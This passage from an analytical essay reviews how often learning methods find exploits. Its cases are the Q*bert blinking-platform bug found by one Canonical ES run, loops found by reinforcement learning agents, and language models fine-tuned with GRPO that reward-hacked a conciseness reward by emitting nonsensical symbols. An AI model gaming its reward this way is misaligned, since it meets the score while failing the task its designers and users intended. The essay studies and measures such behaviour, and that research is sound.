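A reader can still estimate the number of very high scores from the table. If the scores in the other games were close to zero, the published mean and standard deviation imply about eight in 30. But the reader would first have to suspect that the network played two very different kinds of game, and the sentence that would have prompted that suspicion no longer appears.

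The proceedings keep two broader warnings, without linking either to the Q*bert bug: the same trained network can score very differently from different starting conditions, and even the best Breakout network loses quickly from some starts.

In the July conclusion, however, the authors write that both methods they tested have high variance, between training runs with the same settings and between rollouts of one trained network. The preprint's conclusion, from February, discusses future work combining evolution strategies with reinforcement learning and doesn't mention variance.

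They propose to deal with the variance between runs by managing a "meta population", training several solutions side by side and giving more computing time to the promising ones. This could save effort on stuck runs, but it wouldn't by itself make a trained network more reliable from one start to the next. On Q*bert it would also favour the exploit, because a run averaging 263,242 points would look far more promising than one averaging 16,673.

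### The authors' reading: a sign of exploration

Both versions of the paper list variety between runs among the advantages of evolution strategies. According to the paper, these methods explore better on some problems, so different training runs can "converge to qualitatively different solutions". The abstract reports that the networks exploit the environment and do much better in some games but get stuck with mediocre strategies in others. The paper presents the exploits as a strength that could complement reinforcement learning.

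The researchers gave a possible reason in a statement to The Register, quoted by Alphr. The bug might appear only if the player does something that seems wasteful, such as losing time or a life. If so, they argued, it would be extremely hard for standard reinforcement learning to discover, because that method learns from rewards along the way and so favours strategies that bring rewards quickly. An evolution strategy uses only the final score, so a poor start does no harm if a very large gain follows.

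The Q*bert results support the claim about variety. One Canonical ES run ended with a network that used the exploit, another with a network that scored almost the same in every game, and the third with a network whose score depended heavily on how the game started.

The Q*bert results don't show that evolution strategies explore better than reinforcement learning, because the Freiburg team trained no reinforcement learning networks. The team compared styles of play by looking at solutions from both kinds of method. A fair test would be to train a reinforcement learning method on Q*bert many times, without clipping the rewards, and count how many runs found the bug.

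The argument about wasteful play is also weaker than it first seemed. The one condition that players later identified is a fraction-of-a-second pause before the first jump, which puts the player at almost no disadvantage. Nobody has established whether the three lost lives matter. If they don't, the main obstacle for any learning method is the timing, and the argument is no reason to expect an evolution strategy to be better at that.

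The July conclusion also differs from the introduction in treating runs that end in different places as a problem to fix rather than as evidence of exploration. Both views can be right, since someone who can do ten runs may welcome the variety, but it is a risk for someone who can do only one.

### The sceptical reading: a lucky accident

On AtariAge, the user jaybird3rd thought that, from the video, the program seemed to have "stumbled upon" the bug "by accident" rather than through sophisticated analysis. Another user, Atariboy, doubted that a program could be clever enough to lose three lives on purpose.

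The researchers' account of the discovery matches jaybird3rd's. They suspected that one offspring ran into the bug by chance during training. But one accident can't explain why the final network triggered the bug in more than a quarter of its test games. After the first lucky game, selection must have favoured similar offspring over many iterations. Journalists mostly got this right. The Verge and CIO Dive both pointed out that the program wasn't actively looking for flaws.

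Another reason for scepticism is statistical, since an unusual event reveals little about typical performance. In the published results, only eight of the 90 games that the three Canonical ES networks played involved the bug. At that rate, someone who trained one network and played one game would have about a 9 percent chance of a score near a million.

Three runs are too few to show whether the exploit is rare or common among training runs. Canonical ES still ties with OpenAI ES at eight wins each once the Q*bert row is reassigned, so the accident doesn't count against the method as a whole.

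### A third reading: one occurrence is enough

The failure rate hardly matters to people who collect examples of unintended behaviour. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the researcher Victoria Krakovna introduced a master list of cases in which a program satisfies its stated objective but not the designer's intent. The list is meant for behaviour that is clearly a hack, not just a poor solution.

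A copy of the list *Specification Gaming Examples* has an entry called "Qbert - million", which quotes the preprint on the blinking platforms but leaves out the 22 failures. The list has columns for the description, the video and the source, but none for frequency. The copy also has an entry for the Coily trick, which says that killing the enemy earns an extra life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues withdrew that explanation in July 2018, but the copy, which includes work from 2021, still gave it more than two years later.

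DeepMind (2020) takes a similar view of such behaviour in general. It calls specification gaming "a good sign" in that the program has found a new way to achieve its objective, but a problem when people want the intended outcome. It attributes the problem to how people specified the task, not to the learning algorithm.

A single success is enough to support the central claim that the flaw exists and that a search guided only by the score can reach it. The demonstration on a real console strengthens the claim by ruling out an emulator fault. Another entry on the list describes how a program called Go-Explore learned to stay in a treasure room in Montezuma's Revenge and collect unlimited points. AtariAge user Supergun had mentioned a treasure-room glitch in that game in March 2018 as a reason to think the Q*bert bug might be genuine.

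The list can't show how often any method finds such flaws, or which method is best at it, because people submit only the cases in which something strange happened. It includes exploits found by both reinforcement learning and evolution, so the Q*bert entry is no evidence that evolution strategies are especially good at finding bugs.

The failure rate matters to anyone who wants to catch a flaw before relying on a score. If this network triggers the bug in 8 of 30 games with random starts, a tester who watches one game will miss it 73 percent of the time, and one who watches five will miss it 21 percent of the time.

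## Repeated runs and stricter testing, 2018 to 2021

Three training runs were too few to tell how often Canonical ES finds the Q*bert bug. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups trained the same method many more times, tested networks in less predictable games, or proposed better ways to average the results. Their work shows how much training runs can differ, but none repeated the Q*bert experiment.

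### Five runs on nine games

In 2019, Fuks and colleagues in Freiburg came closest to repeating the original experiment. They trained Canonical ES five times on each of nine games, with almost the same settings as before. They kept seven of the original eight games, dropped Q*bert, and added Bank Heist and Phoenix, so their 45 runs give no new estimate of how often the method finds the bug.

The table shows the mean scores after 10 hours on 400 processors, the same amount of training that the 2018 paper labels "5 hours".

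| Game | Five runs of Canonical ES, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,975; 1,825; 908; 809; 778 |
| Breakout | 117; 89; 77; 25; 15 |
| Enduro | 122; 120; 97; 29; 25 |
| Pong | 21; 14; 12; 8; 0 |
| Space Invaders | 2,335; 2,227; 2,226; 2,019; 1,346 |

None of the nine games produced an outlier as large as the one on Q*bert in 2018, when the best run scored 16 times as much as the median run. In these games, the best run never scored more than 2.2 times the median. Runs that fell far behind were more common, as in Enduro. The worst Pong network scored 0 in all 30 test games. A finished game of Pong always has a winner, so those games probably reached the step limit.

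Together with the three from 2018, there are eight comparable Breakout runs. Five averaged 77 points or more, and three averaged 25 or less. The gap may separate networks that had learned to tunnel through the wall from those that hadn't, though Fuks and colleagues did not check this. If so, five successes in eight give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 24 to 91 percent for the share of runs that learn to tunnel. The 2018 runs alone, with two successes in three, would give 9 to 99 percent.

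### Starting with short games

Fuks and colleagues ran these experiments to test a technique called progressive episode lengths. Training begins with very short games, and the program doubles the step limit at each new stage. The first limit is half the average length of a game played with random moves, or about 350 steps in Space Invaders. Shorter games let the program test more networks in the same time. After 2 hours of training, the better of two schedules raised scores by an average of 80 percent.

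Space Invaders was an exception. During the first 2 hours, the short games ended before the mother ship arrived, so networks could not score by hitting it. The limit on game length was much higher by the end of training, but after 10 hours four of the five ordinary runs still outscored all ten runs that had started with short games.

A short limit could hide the Q*bert bug in the same way, because the bug gives no points until the network has completed the first pyramid. Suppose, hypothetically, that this takes 400 steps. With a limit of 350 steps, no offspring would reach the bug. With a limit of 700, the bug would add about 40 points on each of the remaining 300 steps, or 12,000 points. That would probably place the offspring near the top of the ranking, and Canonical ES would then give it almost the same weight as if it had scored a million. The limit therefore does the most harm when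 it ends the game before the bug starts adding points.

Progressive lengths might also help the search find the bug, since the early stages would allow more iterations of practice on the first pyramid. Without runs on Q*bert, we can't tell which effect would be larger.

### A hundred seeds

Atari runs took too much computation to repeat a hundred times, but runs on simulated robots took much less. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained simulated robots with a simplified relative of OpenAI ES. It keeps the mirrored perturbations, and some versions ignore pairs that scored poorly in both directions, much as Canonical ES ignores offspring outside the top μ. Each motor command is a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings, with no neural network.

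The team trained this method on six standard tasks in which a simulated body learns to move. They first followed common practice and used three seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so each new seed gives a new training run. For each task, they tried a range of settings on the same three seeds, kept the settings that led to the fastest learning, and compared the results with published scores for other methods.

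They then trained with the chosen settings on 100 new seeds. The method succeeded about 70 percent of the time on five of the tasks, but only 20 percent of the time on Walker2d, in which a two-legged figure has to walk. In the earlier comparison, all three Walker2d runs reached the target reward, after an average of 24,000 practice episodes. If the true success rate is 20 percent, three random seeds would all succeed less than 1 percent of the time. Choosing the settings on the same three seeds probably made the method look much more reliable than it was.

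The three-seed results had ranked the method highly. It needed fewer simulation steps than OpenAI ES on all four tasks for which both had scores, and it learned faster on Walker2d than two versions of the natural gradient method. The conference version, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, reports that a more thorough evaluation "reveals worse performance". But its scores for the other methods came from earlier papers, and those methods were not retrained on 100 seeds. Their scores might have dropped just as far, so the study casts doubt on the earlier ranking but does not establish a new one.

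Some of the weaker seeds only needed more training, while others led to a poor strategy that the search could not improve. With the slower seeds, the simulated humanoid learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirl. OpenAI had seen similar variety in its own humanoids as a sign of exploration. Mania and colleagues treated it as a reason to use many seeds, so that researchers can count how often a search gets stuck.

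This was affordable because a typical humanoid run took about 16 processor hours. A single Freiburg run on Atari took 4,000.

### Ten seeds on Q*bert

In *Let's Play Again* (2019), Clary, Foley and colleagues repeated training runs on Q*bert, but with reinforcement learning rather than evolution strategies. They trained three methods from OpenAI's software library (A2C, ACKTR and PPO2) on five Atari games, with ten seeds each, and had every trained network play 100 test games.

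On Q*bert, A2C averaged 2,425.4 points with a standard error of 53.8, but few games ended near that average. The scores of individual networks formed two clusters, and the average lay in the gap between them. The small standard error makes the average look very reliable, but it measures only how precisely the games estimate the average. The Freiburg network's 263,242 points had the same problem, though A2C's scores involved no exploit.

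The scoring rules may explain the two clusters, a possibility Clary and colleagues do not discuss. A player who dies just before completing the first pyramid misses a bonus of 3,100 points, so scores slightly below 3,625 should be fairly rare. Clary and colleagues doubt that the game itself causes the clusters, because they did not appear in the ACKTR and PPO2 results. Both views could be partly right if those two methods nearly always completed the first pyramid.

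If the standard error covers all 1,000 games, it also rules out the blinking-platform bug in the A2C results, because a single score near a million would have raised it to about 1,000. In that case, none of the ten A2C runs showed the exploit in testing. This is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning can't find the bug, since zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 31 percent.

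In Space Invaders, by contrast, two clusters appeared only when Clary and colleagues combined the scores of all ten networks. A mean and standard deviation can't distinguish this case from Q*bert, so the researchers recommend publishing the whole distribution of scores for each of several seeds. They point out that this adds little computation, because playing more test games takes far less than training another network.

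They also recommend correcting the score of a network chosen as the best of several, for example by retesting it, as Uber's team did in the revised version of its genetic algorithm paper.

### Sticky actions and a bug that depends on timing

Neither Clary and colleagues nor the Freiburg team used sticky actions, which make the emulator randomly repeat the previous joystick input. Machado and colleagues recommend a 25 percent chance of repetition in every frame. A new input then takes effect at once 75 percent of the time, one frame late 19 percent of the time, and later than that 6 percent of the time.

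Machado and colleagues tested this on the Brute, the algorithm that memorises sequences of actions. Its average score in Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. They also reproduced an earlier result by Hausknecht and Stone, who evolved networks with and without randomness during training. The networks evolved without randomness did much worse when tested with it.

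The Freiburg network belongs to the second group, except that its training games used no-op starts. It responds to the screen, so it is not a pure memoriser like the Brute. But its success depended on the exact start, which suggests that small delays would disrupt the sequence of moves that led to the bug.

Triggering the bug may not require exact timing. Glen Sampson did it on a real console, and a person copying moves by hand can't hit every frame exactly. If the countdown theory is right, the last hop also only has to fall within about half of Coily's movement cycle. Sticky actions might therefore replace reliable success from eight of the 30 starts with a smaller chance of success from every start.

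Stricter testing would probably reduce the points earned from the bug more than the chance of triggering it. To earn close to a million points, the network has to keep hopping on the blinking pyramid for most of the 25,000 steps without falling off. It holds each input for four frames, so a new input has a 1 in 256 chance of being lost entirely. That could happen almost a hundred times in a full-length game, and a stray hop near the edge would stop the scoring. If the network fell after 1,000 steps on average, it would earn about 40,000 points from the bug.

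Training with sticky actions could produce yet another result. The search might find a safer way to collect the points, or it might trigger the bug too rarely to learn to exploit it.

No one seems to have published the direct test, which would be to replay the Freiburg network with sticky actions switched on. Machado and colleagues report Q*bert scores under sticky actions, averaging 9,876 points over five runs for DQN and 6,993 over 24 runs for Sarsa(λ), a method that uses hand-designed picture features. The spread between runs is far too small for any of them to have relied on the bug regularly. But these are different algorithms, so their scores don't show how sticky actions would affect the Freiburg network.

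### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues changed how researchers summarise the scores, whereas sticky actions change the games themselves. For a case study, they trained five reinforcement learning methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with two to three hours of play per game. They drew small samples from these runs to see what a team with fewer runs would have reported. Even with 50 runs, the median score across games remained quite uncertain.

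"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" (2021) recommends the interquartile mean. A researcher pools the normalised scores of all runs on all games, removes the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. The result varies less from one set of runs to another than the median does.

The interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, doesn't work well on the three Canonical ES runs for Q*bert alone, which scored 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. A quarter of three runs is 0.75 of a run, so the result depends on how a program handles the fraction. Rounding down to zero removes no runs and gives the ordinary mean, 95,017. Rounding up to one leaves only the median, 16,673. Giving the best and worst runs a quarter of their normal weight produces 55,845.

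The measure works better on a longer list. The earlier human-normalised comparison covered five games, which makes 15 runs per method.

| Human-normalised score, 15 runs | Canonical ES | OpenAI ES (Freiburg version) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 240 | 81 |
| Interquartile mean | 98 | 82 |
| Interquartile mean, with successful Q*bert games replaced by failed ones | 88 | 82 |

Canonical ES leads by a factor of three on the mean, but by only about a fifth on the interquartile mean. The smaller lead agrees much better with the original paper's count of wins, which was roughly even. Replacing the successful Q*bert games lowers the interquartile mean only from 98 to 88, but would cut the mean by more than half.

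### Intervals from three runs

Agarwal and colleagues also want every average reported with a bootstrap interval. A program draws a sample of runs from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95 percent of those averages. When there are several games, it samples separately within each game, which makes the bootstrap "stratified".

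Resampling three runs of one game with replacement gives only 27 equally likely draws. For Canonical ES on Q*bert, eight of them leave out the run with the exploit, and one consists of that run three times. The 95 percent interval for the mean extends from 5,137 to 263,242, the full range of the data. That width is appropriate, because the average of 95,017 is almost worthless as a forecast.

The same procedure gives OpenAI ES a much narrower interval, 4,300 to 12,775, but a bootstrap only resamples observed scores. If one OpenAI ES run in ten found the bug, three runs would all miss it 73 percent of the time, and the interval would not reflect it. Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals based on three runs include the true value less often than the stated 95 percent.

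Later guides give similar advice. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons but notes that it generally needs more data to give narrow intervals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote" and also recommends the bootstrap.

### What trimming hides

The interquartile mean is a sensible way to compare typical performance, but it discards the runs most useful for finding unusual behaviour. In the 15 Canonical ES runs, the three highest scores came from the Q*bert exploit and the two best Breakout networks. Trimming removes both the exploit and a Breakout network that had learned to tunnel through the wall, which is a good and legitimate strategy.

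The interquartile mean also doesn't depend on how extreme the removed scores are. It would still be 98 if the exploiting run had averaged 18,000 points instead of 263,242. A tester who saw only this mean would have no reason to watch the Q*bert games and could miss the flaw.

Agarwal and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They recommend publishing a performance profile as well, which shows the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. For the same five games, the profile includes these points:

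| Human-normalised score | Canonical ES runs above it | OpenAI ES runs above it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| 200 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 1,000 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The two methods look similar at the human level, and the single run above 1,000 is easy to see. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes both the profile and the interquartile mean, so researchers can use them together.

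A profile of runs still averages the scores from each network's test games, so it would show one run at almost 20 times the human level but not that the network failed in 22 of its 30 games. The distribution that Clary and colleagues recommend would show these failures, and for the Freiburg network it would require only a list of 30 scores.

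## Whether later work bore out the claims for evolution strategies, 2018 to 2026

Chrabaszcz and colleagues presented evolution strategies as a viable alternative to reinforcement learning, and as methods that sometimes learn to exploit a game and then do much better. Later results give little support to the claim about exploits, because reinforcement learning agents have also reached very high Q*bert scores and found loopholes. On Atari, evolution strategies kept up with the reinforcement learning methods of 2015 to 2017 but not with later ones. Since 2025, researchers have also used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models. The best-known paper on this use claims that they are less likely to find exploits, which is almost the opposite of the earlier claim.

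### Very high Q*bert scores from reinforcement learning

Public leaderboards list four reinforcement learning methods with higher Q*bert scores than the Freiburg network's average of 263,242 points. The table converts each score into completed rounds at 3,625 points per round.

| Method | Listed score | Equivalent rounds | Time per round in a 30-minute game |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 351,000 | 97 | 19 seconds |
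| R2D2 | 409,000 | 113 | 16 seconds |
| QR-DQN | 573,000 | 158 | 11 seconds |
| Agent57 | 580,000 | 160 | 11 seconds |

QR-DQN dates from late 2017. If its listed score comes from the original paper, a reinforcement learning method had scored above the Freiburg average before the Freiburg preprint appeared.

The scores are not enough to determine how the agents earned the points. A very fast player who finished a round every 11 to 19 seconds would reach them by ordinary play. A network that found the blinking platforms would reach them too, since the Freiburg rate of about 600 points a second would yield 580,000 points in 16 minutes. An average of 580,000 could also come from some games near a million and many poor ones. Distinguishing these possibilities would require the scores of individual games or a recording.

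Readers also can't tell from a single listed score how many training runs the researchers did or how they chose among them. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) say in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that researchers commonly report the best policy found during training, and they object to this because it biases scores upwards.

Reward clipping might even help a reinforcement learning agent learn the Q*bert bug. Toromanoff and colleagues explain that agents trained with clipped rewards prefer many small rewards to a single large one. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row bring one reward of 300 points, which clipping reduces to 1, so the agent avoids strikes and knocks the pins down one at a time. If the endless Q*bert bonus arrives in small instalments, as the countdown theory implies, a clipped agent that found it by chance would receive a steady stream of rewards.

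The same team found that reinforcement learning agents readily settle into loops. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the agent changes level, and their agent collected the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. They saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. These loops earned poor scores, unlike the one in Q*bert, but they are evidence against any general rule that reinforcement learning fails to find repetitive tricks.

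### Time limits and score counters

The number of points an agent can earn from an endlessly repeatable trick depends on when the researchers stop the game. Toromanoff and colleagues report that most recent papers allowed 30 minutes of play, while Machado and colleagues allowed five. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, where a good agent never dies, the longer limit alone makes scores six times as high. The Freiburg limit of almost 28 minutes was close to the 30-minute standard. In a five-minute game, the Q*bert bug could earn at most about 180,000 points.

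Toromanoff and colleagues prefer to set no practical limit on game length. Their SABER rules allow up to 100 hours and end a game early only after five minutes without any reward. The blinking-platform bug would never trigger the five-minute rule, because the score keeps rising. When averaging across games, they limit the effect of endless play by capping the score for such a game at twice the human world record.

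An agent can also lose points by playing for a very long time. In Asterix, the emulator sends a reward of minus one million when the score reaches a million, so an agent that plays almost perfectly can end up with a lower score than a weaker one. The team found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender. They do not list Q*bert, but according to the Atari Compendium, players can roll over that game's score counter too. If the emulator treats Q*bert like Asterix, doubling the Freiburg time limit might have erased the first million points instead of adding a second million.

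The team also compared agents with the best human scores. The median human world record is about 4,400 on the normalised scale, where 100 is the score of the usual human reference player. Canonical ES's normalised score of 714 on Q*bert, which includes points from the bug, looks much less superhuman by that comparison.

In Asteroids, Rainbow, a 2017 combination of six improvements to DQN, did not reach endless play in any of five training runs. Rainbow-IQN, the team's extension of Rainbow, reached it in all five. The team had picked games for repeated runs partly because the first runs differed, but excluding those first runs still leaves four out of four against none out of four (p ≈ 0.03). The Freiburg result on Q*bert, where one run in three exploited the bug against none for the other method, is far weaker evidence of a difference between methods.

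### Competitive with which reinforcement learning?

The Freiburg team trained no reinforcement learning agents, so its case for evolution strategies as an alternative rested largely on OpenAI's results. OpenAI wrote that its method matched A3C's final performance on most Atari games while using three to ten times as much data. "Most" somewhat overstates the result, since the evolution strategy scored lower than A3C in 28 of the 51 games.

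Fuks and colleagues published a set of 45 repeated Canonical ES runs on Atari in 2019, and no larger set seems to have appeared since. On Space Invaders, their five ordinary runs scored between 1,346 and 2,335. Rainbow-IQN scored 7,385 on the same game after 200 million frames, more than three times the best of the five. With ten copies of the game running at once and about six times as many frames, it reached 24,183.

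The test conditions differed. Rainbow-IQN's lead is more impressive because it played with sticky actions, but less impressive because one of its settings was chosen using Space Invaders. Such differences can have a large effect on scores. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, its median score fell from 4.2 to 2.6 percent of the human record, a drop almost as large as the gap between Rainbow and the much older DQN. A small lead between scores from different papers therefore means very little, though a threefold lead is harder to dismiss.

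On Q*bert, the two Canonical ES runs without the blinking-platform bug scored 16,673 and 5,137, in the same range as A2C's 15,759 and DQN's 9,876. The leaderboard scores are at least 21 times the higher of the two Canonical ES scores.

The case for evolution strategies was stronger on speed. OpenAI trained an Atari network in about an hour on 720 processors, while Toromanoff and colleagues needed almost a week per game on one graphics processor. Someone with a large cluster and little time might reasonably have preferred the evolution strategy, even with a lower final score.

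### Fine-tuning language models

A language model generates text one piece, or token, at a time. Fine-tuning adjusts a model that has already learned from a large body of text, for example by rewarding correct answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning, most commonly in these studies a form called GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely.

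Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, replaced it with a simple relative of OpenAI ES. Their method makes 30 perturbed copies of the model in each iteration and weights every copy by its z-scored reward (the reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation), whereas Canonical ES ranks the copies and keeps the best.

Z-scoring rewards is less robust to outliers than ranking them. If 29 copies earn the same reward and one earns more, that copy receives half of the total absolute weight, however small its lead. Under Canonical ES in the main Freiburg comparison, the best copy received 8 percent. A single copy that found an exploit could therefore influence one update much more here than in the Q*bert runs.

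The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. On all seven models tested, the evolution strategy beat every version of reinforcement learning that Qiu and colleagues tried. They used the same settings for the evolution strategy throughout, but searched for good settings separately for each reinforcement learning experiment. The size of the lead depended heavily on the reinforcement learning implementation. The smallest model solved 14.4 percent of the puzzles when trained with the evolution strategy, 13.0 percent with one version of GRPO, and 0.5 percent with another. The results table gives one accuracy per model and method, with no spread across training runs.

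### Stability and reward hacking in one experiment

The claims about stability and exploits come mainly from a different task. Qiu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to give concise answers, with a reward based on length and not directly on correctness. They trained on two questions, one of them "3 + 5", tested on eight others, and did four training runs for each setting. Some GRPO models learned to produce a few nonsensical symbols, which satisfied the reward without answering anything, a behavior known as reward hacking.

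GRPO can include a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour, and the table shows how the results changed with it.

| Method | Reward, mean ± standard deviation | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | None reported |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | None reported |
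| ES, smaller perturbations | 0.889 ± 0.004 | None reported |
| ES, larger perturbations | 0.919 ± 0.008 | None reported |

The evolution strategy was clearly steadier in this test. Qiu and colleagues reported that GRPO's standard deviation was 15.5 times that of the evolution strategy, but they got that figure by dividing the largest GRPO value by the smallest evolution-strategy value. Comparing each method's highest-reward setting gives a ratio of just under 5. Their table also leaves out settings with a mean reward of 0.85 or below.

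The averages leave out the models that hacked the reward. Excluding them is defensible, since a high reward for gibberish would make GRPO look better than it was. But the rows marked "in some runs" therefore cover only models that didn't hack the reward, and readers can't tell whether one run in four or three in four went wrong. The Freiburg average didn't show how often exploits occurred either, although it included an exploiting run, which raised it enormously.

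The eight runs in the table are weak evidence that the evolution strategy avoids hacking. None of them showed hacking, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 37 percent, and all eight used one model, one reward and the same two questions.

### Can the same method find exploits and resist them?

Qiu and colleagues offer two reasons why evolution strategies should exploit flaws in the reward less often. First, reinforcement learning adds randomness at every token, so it has many chances to sample a token that cheats the reward. Second, an evolution strategy improves the average score of a neighbourhood of perturbed models, so it should not favour a cheating model whose neighbours score badly.

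The argument about neighbours fits the result in Uber's maze, where OpenAI ES moved away from a corridor that only a few robots could get through. But the argument doesn't apply to an exploit that many neighbours share. The Q*bert bug was probably such an exploit, because Canonical ES learns a trick only if it recurs among the offspring. Chrabaszcz et al. and Qiu et al. could therefore both be right about their own cases.

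A commenter on the LessWrong post *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* similarly argued that an evolution strategy with very small perturbations estimates nearly the same quantity as reinforcement learning, and that only larger perturbations smooth the objective. The commenter accepted that smoothing might favour broader solutions but doubted that this would reduce reward hacking in general. The comment gives no data, but an experiment could test this opinion by varying the size of the perturbations and counting the hacked runs.

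### Retests in 2026

Other groups soon repeated parts of the comparison. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (January 2026), Abdi, Gupta and colleagues applied Qiu and colleagues' code to two small models on four tasks, but used a different GRPO implementation. GRPO did better than evolution strategies in seven of the eight comparisons. Qiu and colleagues also tested these two models on one of the four tasks, Countdown.

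| Countdown accuracy (%) | ES, Qiu | Best GRPO, Qiu | ES, Abdi | GRPO, Abdi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 27.8 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

On the Llama model, the evolution strategy performed about the same in both studies, but GRPO did more than twice as well in the later study as in the original. The evolution strategy's original lead may therefore have been due more to a weak GRPO baseline than to the strategy itself. Abdi and colleagues write that the two methods are within 3 to 4 percentage points of each other, but the last row of the table shows a 22-point gap. They report the highest accuracy reached during training, which makes both methods look better, and they acknowledge that evolution strategies have high variance with only 30 copies.

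They also found that the evolution strategy damaged skills the model already had. During training on Countdown, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by about 10 percent from its best level with the evolution strategy but stayed stable with GRPO. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, 2026) dispute that this is a general problem. They found that skills outside the training task mostly survived when the training set was larger, and they attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small set of examples.

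Results from Ba and colleagues do support a version of the exploration claim. On four sets of mathematics problems, GRPO raised the average rate of correct first answers from 47.7 to 52.9 percent, while the evolution strategy raised it only to 49.9. But when models had 32 attempts at each problem, the evolution strategy was slightly ahead, with at least one correct answer 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 for GRPO. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also argues that evolution strategies preserve a broader range of solutions.

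Ba and colleagues looked at variety among the answers of one trained model, whereas Chrabaszcz and colleagues described separate training runs that ended with different strategies. A model can give varied answers even if every training run produces much the same model.

Stability also depends on the implementation. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) used two mirrored pairs of perturbed copies per update, with three seeds, three model sizes and two tasks. Accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six combinations of model and task with z-scoring, and in none without it. With two pairs, z-scoring makes the update the same size whether the difference between the pairs is large or negligible, so training continues to take full steps on almost no information. Ba and colleagues, who used 32 perturbations in their main experiments, found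 that z-scoring improved training.

Some of the newer work no longer compares the method with reinforcement learning. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) builds each perturbation from two thin matrices to reduce computation for very large models. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) halve the number of evaluations per perturbation and report improvements over the 2025 method in eleven of fourteen settings, with no significant loss. Like the main Freiburg comparison, theirs shows which of two evolution strategies works better.

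### Why the language-model results don't settle the Atari question

The Q*bert network started from random parameters and learned from a score with no practical ceiling, in a game where a fraction of a second decided whether the bug appeared. A language model starts with most of its skills, so the perturbations only have to adjust them. The Countdown and mathematics tasks mostly reward correct answers, which leaves less room for an exploit. How often evolution strategies hack a conciseness reward doesn't show whether they are unusually good at finding timing bugs in games, and it doesn't change the fact that the Freiburg result was one run out of three.

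The studies also don't show how often models hacked the reward. Abdi and colleagues, Ba and colleagues, and Cho and Han report accuracy, and Qiu and colleagues write only that GRPO "sometimes" hacked the reward. Qiu and colleagues must have identified each hacked model to leave it out of the averages, so they could publish the count without further training.
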